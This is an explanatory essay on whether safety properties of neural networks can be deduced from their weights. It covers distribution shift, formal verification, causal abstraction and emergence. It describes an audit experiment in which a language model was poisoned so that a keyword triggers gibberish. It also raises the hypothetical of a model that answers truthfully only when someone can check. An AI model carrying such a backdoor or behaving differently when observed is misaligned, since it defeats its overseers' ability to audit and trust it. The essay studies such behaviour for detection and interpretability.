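# Can the safety-relevant properties of large neural networks be deduced from their weights and architecture?

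## What would be deduced, and from what

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a few simple operations. What it computes depends on a long list of numbers, the weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the outputs suit some task. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and chatbots all rest on such functions, and the largest have many billions of weights. Anyone with the file of a trained network can read every weight exactly. *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, in the Hindustan Times, gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples. But nobody can reliably predict from billions of such numbers what a chatbot will do in a situation that its developers never tried. Such predictions may be impossible in principle, they may just require too much computation, or we may lack the right concepts.

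Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, observes that the weights and the plan for combining them fully specify what a network does on all possible inputs, and asks why researchers do not simply train a second model to turn weights into interpretations. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, draws the opposite conclusion about the same weights. He thinks this list of numbers is so complex that the only way to use it is to run the network on exactly the input in question, and that "there is no deductive way to prove any general property of the device" across a set of inputs. Much of their disagreement comes from what each expects a deduction to deliver.

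### Weights, activations and training

The basic part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias, which is also counted as a weight), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The architecture specifies the number of layers and units and the sequence of operations. A forward pass is one complete calculation from input to output. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, but each forward pass computes new activations from its input, so a file of weights contains no activations.

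Weights and architecture together form the network's low-level description. Hardly anyone writes it by hand. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put it, developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break that process into its components: an architecture f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights; a dataset; an objective L(θ), which measures how badly the network does on the data; and a learning rule. In its plainest form the rule is

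θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which L changes as each weight increases. The rule moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, and the learning rate η scales the step. Training also needs starting weights, which developers usually draw at random. All of this makes up the training recipe.

A deduction can start from the trained weights, to find out what that particular network will do, or from the training recipe, to find out what sort of network it will produce, perhaps before anyone has paid to train it. The recipe determines the trained weights if it includes the starting weights and every other random choice, but calculating them from the recipe means carrying out the training run. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", Simon and colleagues write. They see complexity as the obstacle and expect to find regularities underneath it.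 *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) agrees that lack of access is not the problem but is less hopeful about theory. It attributes the opacity of learning to sensitivity to the starting weights, dependence on the data, and feedback, since the weights shape the gradient that then changes them.

### Two networks with the same scores

A pair of very small networks shows what is at stake:

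f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

g(x) = ReLU(x)

Both f and g fit the same architecture, with one input, two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), and an output that is a weighted sum of the two activations. They differ only in their output weights, which are 1 and −2 in f and 1 and 0 in g.

Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged, and all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. In that range x − 1 is never positive, so the unit ReLU(x − 1) outputs zero and f(x) = g(x) = x. Both networks are therefore correct on the training data and on any test inputs from the same range. At x = 3, however, f returns 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, while g correctly returns 3.

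This can be deduced from the weights without trying the input 3, whereas no amount of testing between 0 and 1 would have revealed it. The unit ReLU(x − 1) switches on at x = 1 and enters the sum with weight −2. For x > 1, f therefore has slope 1 − 2 = −1 and equals 2 − x, which is negative when x > 2.

A distribution shift is a change between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives later. For f and g, inputs between 0 and 1 are in-distribution, and the input 3 is out-of-distribution. Although this example is artificially small, the same limit applies to large networks, where success on familiar inputs constrains behaviour on other inputs only as far as something links the two. In the example, the only link is a weight that had no influence on the score.

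One can also deduce from the training recipe how a network like f arises. The gradient for the output weight on ReLU(x − 1) is proportional to that unit's activation, which is zero on every training input. The plain learning rule therefore never changes this weight, and a network that starts with −2 there keeps it. One can deduce whether training produces f or g if the recipe lists the starting weights, but at most the probability of each if it specifies only that they are random. Many developers use a rule that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and under that rule the −2 would drift towards 0 and f towards g.

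Real networks show the same pattern. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) examined networks trained to play simple video games on a ten-by-ten board. If a kind of object never appeared in a cell during training, the weights on the corresponding input received no gradient and kept their small starting values. A map of the first layer's weights is therefore nearly a record of where objects appeared on the board.

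### What form the safety claim takes

The question "Is this network safe?" is too vague to settle by deduction, because safety-relevant properties differ in their logical form, and the same network can do well under one form and badly under another. We can treat a negative output as dangerous, as a crude stand-in for harm.

| Form of the claim | Question about the example | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
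| One given input | Is the output negative at x = 3? | Yes | No |
| Average over a known distribution | What is the mean error for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1? | 0 | 0 |
| Every input in a stated set | Is the output at least 0 for every number x? | No | Yes |
| Frequency of a rare failure | How often is the output negative if x follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.2? | About once in 22,000 | Never |
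| Inputs of a kind nobody has described | Does harm follow when x comes from an unforeseen source? | Open | Open |

Most evaluations of AI systems report averages. Simon and colleagues also see theory making progress on averages, in work that favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. The average can be the wrong target for safety, however. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the mean does not summarise what matters when losses have a long tail, because a system with an excellent average can still occasionally fail severely.

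A claim about every input needs a proof. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal verification tools can prove some properties. One is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input alters the output. Others link ranges of inputs to permitted outputs, as in ACAS Xu, a family of networks for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. The report adds that when a property need only hold with a certain probability, engineers can estimate that probability by sampling, though samples may miss rare events. In the table's exponential case, the chance that x exceeds 2 is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000, so a tester who draws 1,000 inputs has about a 96% chance of seeing no failure. A line of algebra gives the threshold at x = 2 from the weights, but calculating the failure rate also requires the input distribution, which depends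 on the world in which the network will run.

A proof about every input also covers inputs that nobody has described. For instance, g never gives a negative output for any number. But this rules out harm only because the example defines harm by the output alone. If x were a temperature reading and someone connected a sensor with a different scale, an output of 3 might be harmless or disastrous, and studying g would not settle which. Studying a chatbot's network often can't settle whether a reply is harmful either, because the same words can be sound advice to one person and dangerous to another.

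Such inputs are also a problem for anyone who searches by experiment. *Weight Oracles* (2026) argues that methods based on activations need a forward pass on specific inputs, so they cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless someone knows which inputs to probe. Goworek and colleagues tried auditing from the weights alone. They trained two language models of 190 million weights each and poisoned one so that a certain keyword made it produce gibberish. They then gave the weights as plain text to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large language model, which could not run code. Astra picked out the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When the poison was added only in extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, which the team does not count as good evidence that it did better than guessing. It did not find the keyword or describe its effect in any run. Learning that something is wrong with a model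 is useful to an auditor, but it falls well short of the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set for understanding a network's decision-making, which includes being able to predict its behaviour even on arbitrary inputs.

### Grades of deduction

The other source of confusion is the word "deduce". It covers at least five demands, and they get steeper.

The weakest is determination, which means that the low-level description fixes the property, so two identical networks in identical conditions cannot differ in it. Worden questions even this, because many networks use random seeds, which make their output no longer a reproducible function of the input. But the weights and architecture still fix the behaviour if we count the seed among the conditions, or if we define the behaviour as the probabilities of the various outputs. Determination does not, however, provide a method for working out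 what the property is.

Running the network is one method. It gives f(3) immediately, and it can also reveal relationships the network has learned. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, planted a relationship between laboratory values and the risk of death, and asked Astra to find it. With only the weights, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and recovered one type of relationship in only one run of three. With a calculation tool it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. So in this setting the weights added nothing once Astra could query the network. But the laboratory values all ran from 0 to 10, and the relationship lay inside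 that range. No number of queries would help an auditor who could query f and g only between 0 and 1.

Running a network also cannot establish a claim about every input when the inputs are infinite. The weights of g determine that it is never negative, but no finite number of runs can prove this, because there is always another number to try. When the number of inputs is finite, testing them all is possible in principle but can still be infeasible in practice. For example, a ten-by-ten board whose cells are each on or off has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰.

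An algorithm that always gives an answer can establish things that running the network cannot. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for any fixed on/off pattern the whole network is a linear function. A standard method can find that function's lowest value over a region with flat sides. The two hidden units in f allow at most four patterns, and three occur, making f equal to 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x when x is above 1. Checking each piece shows that f is negative exactly when x is greater than 2. The same procedure works for any finite ReLU network, because n units allow at most 2ⁿ patterns. However, it requires the network's calculation to have a fixed end, which is not guaranteed when the network's outputs change its surroundings and return as inputs without limit.

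The algorithm may still be too slow to use. The game networks of Goworek and colleagues have 64 hidden units, which allows up to 2⁶⁴ patterns. At a billion patterns a second, checking them all would take almost 600 years. Faster methods skip most of the patterns, but how much time they save depends on the network and the property.

The strictest requirement is that people can follow the derivation, as they can for f, where it takes one line. A derivation can take little computation and still fail this requirement. A network with one input and a single hidden layer of a million ReLU units computes a function with at most a million and one straight pieces. A laptop can quickly check every piece and confirm that the output is never negative, but nobody could take in the whole proof.

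Deducing a network's behavior from its weights is possible in networks larger than f, at least when they are built from a plan. In one experiment, Goworek and colleagues had Astra write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Only about 4% of the weights are nonzero. Two language models then translated the network into short programs without running it, and the programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They match it even on boards that could never occur in the game. In the network's plan, two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network was fully legible but not robust. Three versions scored between 307 and 550 on the ordinary game, but the one version tested on altered boards scored 0.5 on a mirrored board and 0.0 on an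 upside-down one. The program gives researchers a chance to work out such failures beforehand.

Deduction has worked much less well on trained networks. The same team trained networks on three further games, so that Astra could not have seen their weights before. Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. From the whack-a-mole network, for example, it named the game and found all nine holes, but it took the moles for things to collect by stepping on them. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The model did local arithmetic well and worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. But Ahmed found no sign that it traced the calculation from input to output, and it mistook a satellite-image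 classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. These results show the limits of two language models working without tools, and they do not rule out that a derivation exists.

People often move from one of these demands to another without noticing. Atkinson moves from determination to the hope of an efficient method, a step that needs its own argument. Worden moves in the other direction. He imagines a device that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge, unexplained table, and holds that nobody could prove anything useful about it because the table is the only theory of the device. There is indeed no short theory, but a program can compare each entry in a finite table with the correct product. If all entries pass, the device multiplies correctly for every pair in the table, which is a general result that doesn't depend on a theory a person could survey. The check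 does need an independent statement of what a correct answer is.

Worden's claim about neural networks fails on f in the same way. A two-line proof from the weights shows that f(x) is at least 0 for every x from 0 to 2, a range that contains infinitely many inputs. His reason for the claim is that an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output. But the slope of f is always 0, 1 or −1, so the output never changes by more than the input does. Every finite ReLU network has a bound of this kind, which can be calculated from its weights. In a large network the bound is often too loose to be useful, and even a tiny change in the output can switch the choice between two nearly equal answers. Worden is writing about large networks, and a narrower version of his claim could still be true of them. Proofs of the properties people care about might take too much computation,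 or nobody might be able to state those properties in terms a proof could use.

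## Translating high-level terms into facts about weights

The properties that people worry about have names like "deceptive" and "robust", which do not occur in a list of weights. Logic alone cannot derive "this network is deceptive" from statements about numbers. Because no premise contains the word "deceptive", the same derivation would work with "purple" in its place and prove that the network is purple. The only conclusions using the word that do follow are empty ones, such as "the network is deceptive or it is not". In the example of f and g, f(3) = −1 follows from the weights, but "f is dangerous at 3" follows only because of the agreement to treat a negative output as dangerous.

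"Robust" is fairly easy to define in terms of numbers, because local robustness concerns only the size of a change to the input and its effect on the output, and a computer can calculate both. A first definition of "deceptive" might be that the network tells a user something it represents as false so that the user will believe it. "Tells", "represents" and "so that" would each need their own definition in terms of numbers, and "believe" refers to the user, who is not part of the network.

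As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the low-level account of a network is already complete, so more low-level detail would not help. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats neural networks as a prime example of the pitfalls of reductionism, because researchers understand each part but not the system. Philosophers of science have a precise account of what reduction requires, and it shows where the difficulty lies.

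### Bridge laws

The account comes from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). A higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if its laws follow logically from the lower-level laws together with bridge laws, which link the higher-level terms to lower-level terms. Nagel's main example was heat. For an idealised gas of N molecules in a volume V, mechanics gives the pressure p by

pV = (2/3) N E,

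where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. The gas law of thermodynamics is pV = N k T, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Mechanics has no term for temperature, so no amount of mechanics yields the gas law on its own. The bridge law E = (3/2) k T fills the gap, and substituting it into the first equation gives the second.

Nagel allowed bridge laws to be definitions, conventions or empirical discoveries. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) reports the philosopher Lawrence Sklar's argument that they must be identities. His example is the Wiedemann–Franz law, which connects how well a metal conducts heat with how well it conducts electricity. We can use it to derive some laws of electrical conduction from laws of thermal conduction, but it doesn't reduce either to the other because it is only a correlation.

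Whether an activation pattern is identical to lying or only correlated with it matters for safety. Suppose a certain activation was high whenever a chatbot lied in testing. This correlation supports predictions about inputs that resemble the tests, but it may not hold under distribution shift. If the activation pattern were identical to lying, it would occur exactly when the chatbot lied, whatever the input.

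### One function, many lists of weights

Identities are hard to find when a high-level property can have many different physical bases, a feature philosophers call multiple realisability. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical with one particular kind of brain state, because an octopus may well feel pain, though its nervous system is very different from ours. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in general. Economics has laws about money, and money can be coins, banknotes or signatures on cheques. A bridge law linking money to physics would have to list everything that could ever serve as money, and physics has no laws about those things as a group.

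Neural networks with different weights can compute the same function. If a is a positive number, then ReLU(ax)/a = ReLU(x), because multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change its sign. So changing the incoming and outgoing weights in the network g from 1 and 1 to 2 and ½ leaves its function the same, as does changing them to a and 1/a for any other positive a.

The order of the hidden units doesn't affect the function either. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the list of weights but not the sum the units feed into. A layer of n distinct hidden units can therefore be ordered in n! ways, each giving a different list of weights for the same function. For the 64 hidden units in the game networks that Goworek and colleagues studied, that is about 10⁸⁹ lists.

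A bridge law therefore can't equate a behaviour with one list of weights, but it can refer to what the lists have in common. Rescaling a unit preserves the product of its incoming and outgoing weights (1 × 1 = 2 × ½), and reordering units preserves any sum over all of them. Networks that arrive at the same behaviour by different methods are harder to cover, because nobody has listed all the methods.

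An auditor can also show that one network is safe without identifying safety with a property of the weights. It is enough to find a condition that the network's weights meet and that guarantees safety, even if other safe networks do not meet it. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* makes a similar point about multiply realisable properties in physics, which may have no uniform reduction and have to be reduced piece by piece. An auditor who works this way may need a new link between weights and safety for each new network. The lack of a uniform link does not make a property strongly emergent, since the weights may still determine it in every case.

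### Causal abstraction

The leading candidate for such a link is causal abstraction, which defines exactly when a network carries out a simpler algorithm. The network and the algorithm must both be causal models. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that gives its value from the values of others. In a network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs. An intervention holds some variables at chosen values, while the other variables' functions still determine theirs.

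Let L be the network and H the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines the correspondence between them, called an alignment, by two things:

- a division of the network's variables into groups that do not overlap, one group for each variable of H, with any variables left over in a group of their own;
- for each variable of H, a map that turns the values of its group into a value of that variable, such that every value of the variable can occur.

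Together the maps give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm. They also give a translation ω from interventions on whole groups to interventions on the algorithm. H is a constructive causal abstraction of L if, for every such intervention i that has a translation,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In other words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

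A cut-down version of an example from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is small enough to check by hand. The four inputs are each 0 or 1 and form two pairs. The answer should be 1 if both pairs match or both pairs mismatch, and 0 otherwise. Psychologists use a version with pictures as a test of abstract thought, which humans and chimpanzees pass. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

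B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network has two hidden layers:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

y = k₁ + k₂

Each input xᵢ corresponds to Aᵢ. The group {h₁, h₂} corresponds to B₁, with B₁ = 1 if h₁ = h₂ and B₁ = 0 otherwise. The group {h₃, h₄} corresponds to B₂ in the same way. The output y corresponds to C, with C = 1 if y = 0 and C = 0 otherwise. k₁ and k₂ don't correspond to any high-level variable.

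On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so the algorithm gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. In the network, only h₄ is positive among the h units, so k₂ = 1 and y = 1, which also translates to C = 0. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair mismatches, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. An intervention can copy these two activations into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) and leave h₃ and h₄ unchanged. Then k₁ and k₂ are both ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so y = 0, which translates to C = 1. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets B₁ to 0 and leaves B₂ at 0, which also gives C = 1.

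With inputs of 0 and 1, each group can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so there are only nine combinations to check. In each, y is the size of the difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. y is zero exactly when both pairs match or both mismatch, so the network and the algorithm always agree.

"B₁ = 1 if and only if h₁ = h₂" is then a bridge law for this network. It lets us apply conclusions about the algorithm to the network, for example that swapping the two members of a pair never changes the answer. The law holds when every input is 0 or 1, but we can calculate from the weights that it can fail under a distribution shift to other values. On the input (0.5, 0, 1, 0), both pairs mismatch, so the algorithm would answer 1, but the network gives y = 0.5, which translates to 0.

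The map lets us read h₁ and h₂ as "the first two are the same" only because the inputs and the output already have a meaning. Geiger and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They also adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A bridge law for "deceptive" would need at least two such variables, one for what the network represents as true and one for what it tells the user. It would also need an account of when the second differs from the first on purpose.

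Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate groups of units. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier search through a network trained on this same matching task, which found no such groups. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of activations, was enough to find the variables. The function that changes the coordinates is called an alignment map, and it is usually found by training. The training procedure swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs of the network and adjusts the map to make the outputs match those of the algorithm. The score is the share of swaps with matching outputs.

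### Too many matches

A learned map might itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme case of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input, that each layer has some state that leads to each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

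In outline, this is because a layer's state identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from it any variable the algorithm uses. At least one state leads to each output, so the map can also send every combination of swapped values to a state that produces the required output.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments the effect also appeared in networks that don't. On the matching task, the most complex maps scored above 80% with networks whose weights were still random. The team also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A model with 410 million weights began to master this task only around training step 3,000, yet a complex map matched it almost perfectly to an algorithm for the task at every stage of training, including before the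 first step.

Putnam and John Searle had raised the same difficulty about physical systems in general. If any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, even a rock runs every program. This is a worse problem for deduction than multiple realisability, which means that many networks can share one high-level description. Multiple realisability matters little to an auditor, who has only one network to examine. But if that network fits many high-level descriptions, its weights do not determine which one the auditor should reason with.

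Geiger and colleagues reply that these maps are gerrymandered and hard to find in practice. That is only partly true of the matching task, where the complex maps failed on one of three algorithms but scored almost perfectly on the other two. In their main reply, they accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since each map gives real control over its behaviour, but they argue that some of these matches explain nothing.

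Surplus explanations can also arise without arbitrary maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was so small that the team could list every circuit in it, meaning every part of the network with a path from input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average 535.8 consistent ways to read the units of each circuit as logic gates. When they started from just two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to locate one or the other in the network.

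The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. These networks are all tiny. Méloux and colleagues grant that large ones may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects this should show why.

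Whether having several explanations matters depends on what one wants to deduce. All the explanations of the XOR network give the same answers for all four inputs, so any of them is enough to predict those answers. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation need only support prediction and control. For safety, untested inputs matter more, and explanations that agreed in testing can diverge on them. For example, "the model answers truthfully" and "the model answers truthfully when someone can check" may fit the same test results equally well.

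### Restricting the maps

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which compute weighted sums of activations. This relies on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along directions in activation space, where a direction is a particular weighted combination of a layer's activations. Some evidence supports the hypothesis. In the experiments with the 410-million-weight language model, a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do contain some.

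Linear maps can also find things that are not there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra unit that registers the gender of a sentence's subject. The unit has no outgoing weights, so it has no influence on anything. Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of how a linear map can exploit it. Let d be the extra unit's value, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let s be the value along a direction that controls the verb, which becomes plural when s is positive. All the subjects are singular, so s = −1 throughout.

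We can also describe the state by u = d and v = s − d. For a sentence about a man, u = −1 and v = 0. If we replace u with 1, its value for a sentence about a woman, keep v fixed, and translate back with s = u + v, we get s = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The test suggests that gender controls the number of the verb, but that connection comes from the map rather than the model.

The team found similar cases in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One case involved the carry in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. In 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to more than 9, so schoolbook addition carries a one to the tens. The team found a coordinate that seemed to hold this carry, since swapping in its value from a sum without a carry could turn the answer 91 into 81. Yet when they deleted the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy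 fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the deletion is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model adds in some other way.

The other remedy is to require correct predictions about new inputs, which exposes some false matches. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the complex map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues think this kind of generalisation separates an explanatory match from an empty one, and researchers have begun to use linear maps to predict where a model will make mistakes. But new inputs of the same kind are not enough. The parasitic features passed on held-out test data, and only the geometry of the map and the deletion test revealed them.

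*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. Another limitation is that nearly correct explanations fail the exact definition of causal abstraction, and these may be the best available for most high-level properties of large networks.

### Is there a level in between?

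All this assumes that a network has a simpler description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) give reasons to doubt that in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand that code. But training produces millions of weights, and nobody can explain how the trained network distinguishes cats from dogs except by referring to those weights.

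Their argument depends on compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but three rules are enough to play without ever losing. No short set of rules is known for Go, and however many rules one writes down, adding more would still improve play considerably. Recognising objects is like Go because it draws on many facts that do not follow from a few principles, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. A network with as much knowledge of the world as a person must store it somewhere. When the paper appeared, researchers could not readily compress image classifiers below about 100,000 weights, and even the compressed versions were unintelligible to a human reader.

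Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas, where temperature and pressure summarize the behavior of a vast number of molecules. Gas molecules are interchangeable, and past events affect them only briefly, but brain cells may each be unique and still be shaped by events as far back as birth. A network's learned weights may likewise each be unique and still reflect what happened early in training.

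If understanding requires a short description, and no short description of a competent network performs as well as the network does, then nobody can understand such a network as a whole. This argument is persuasive, but it concerns everything the network knows, and a safety claim may need only a small part of that. A model could store a million incompressible facts about the world and still have a simple mechanism that determines whether it reports them honestly. The argument also gives less support than it appears to for understanding networks through their training recipe. The architecture, objective and learning rule are short, but the recipe also includes the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge nobody can communicate in any straightforward way, so someone who reasons from the recipe faces the same mass of detail in the data.

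They do not claim that a useful intermediate language is impossible. If one existed, they suggest, people could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. Goworek and colleagues' Breakout network, whose weights GPT-6 Astra wrote from a plan, is a very small-scale success of this kind.

Some AI safety researchers are more pessimistic. They think large networks have no clean level of description above directions in activation space and simple functions of those directions, so any higher-level account will often get the network's behaviour wrong. They compare directions to transistors, because a short description of every transistor in a computer would not tell anyone what its programs do. The comparison also partly counts against their view, because computers do have higher levels of description. However, programmers put those levels there, and training need not produce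 levels that people can understand.

Others reply that high-level concepts can be useful even if their predictions are sometimes wrong. People use very imperfect concepts to predict animals, companies and markets, and can often tell which new situations will be dangerous. A description of a chatbot could be wrong about most of its word choices and still identify the circumstances in which it would deceive. But nobody has had much chance to check whether such descriptions hold in rare and unfamiliar circumstances.

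There is real evidence of intermediate structure, though most of it is fragmentary. Méloux and colleagues cite work that identified a circuit in a language model for naming the person who receives something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time, then abruptly begins to generalise. Its internal complexity typically falls at that point, as if a compact method had replaced the memorised examples. Researchers first saw this on small algorithmic tasks, so it fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that networks compress well where the world is simple.

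*Parasite Features* provides a more telling case. As a check, it applied its method to subject-verb agreement, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", in a language model with a billion weights. The direction that separated singular from plural subjects lined up with the direction that controlled the verb, so grammatical number passed the geometric test that the parasitic features had failed.

Grammatical number is very different from honesty. Other researchers have reported linear directions that separate true statements from false ones, and such a direction could supply one of the two variables that a bridge law for "deceptive" needs. But the model may not use that direction when it answers. If it doesn't, the direction is like the extra unit for gender, and an auditor could read it perfectly without learning whether the model was about to lie.

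## Emergence and what it rules out

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) fully accepted what he called the reductionist hypothesis, that all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, obeys one set of fundamental laws. He also thought physicists knew those laws fairly well. But he denied the "constructionist" hypothesis, that someone who knows the laws can therefore work out from them what large collections of particles will do.

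His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, which chemists draw as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics treat the pyramid and its mirror image alike, so a molecule in a state that never changes must combine both equally. Ammonia therefore doesn't stay in either shape. The nitrogen moves through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody had observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but for the larger ones it makes sense to ignore the symmetry and treat the shape as fixed.

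Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from quantum mechanics without using the molecule's pyramid shape at any stage. He thought this would be extremely difficult, because someone has to think of the shape first. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

This is evidence that such derivations are hard to find, but it doesn't show that they don't exist, and physicists did eventually explain superconductivity. Later work supports Anderson more strongly, with a proof that some large-scale properties of an infinite model system are undecidable. But Anderson's physicist starts only from general laws, whereas someone with the file of a trained network also knows how all the parts of that particular network are connected. Chalmers (2002) makes a similar distinction in *Varieties of Emergence*. He writes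 that even if the laws of chemistry don't follow from the laws of physics, the position of every molecule plausibly follows from the position of every atom.

### Three claims under one word

Many people call properties like superconductivity emergent, but the word covers at least three different claims:

- A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from all the facts about the parts and their arrangement.
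- A property is weakly emergent if it does follow from those facts, but nobody can derive it without simulating the system.
- In machine learning, an ability is emergent if large models have it and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller ones.

Strong emergence in Chalmers's sense rules out deduction by definition. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. In his view, the state of a person's brain determines their state of consciousness, but only through fundamental laws beyond those of physics. But he lists networks of simple threshold units among the systems whose emergent properties can be deduced from the low level, "perhaps with great difficulty".

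Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, criticises a version of strong emergence in which the whole has a causal power over its parts that does not come from the parts. He finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers, then about 25 years old, as evidence that science needs it.

Strongly emergent behaviour in a neural network would be easy to notice. Each activation results from known arithmetic on earlier ones, so such behaviour would appear as an output that differed from the result of that arithmetic. Anyone can repeat the calculation on another computer, and the outputs agree except for differences caused by rounding or deliberate randomness. If Chalmers is right, it may be impossible to deduce from the weights whether a network is conscious, but its behaviour still follows from them.

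Bedau's own definition applies to any system made of parts whose states change according to a rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from that rule, the starting state, and any later input from outside, but only by simulation.

His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which runs on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A pattern of five living cells called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and produces gliders. It settles down after 1,103 steps, but nobody knows how to find that out except by running the game.

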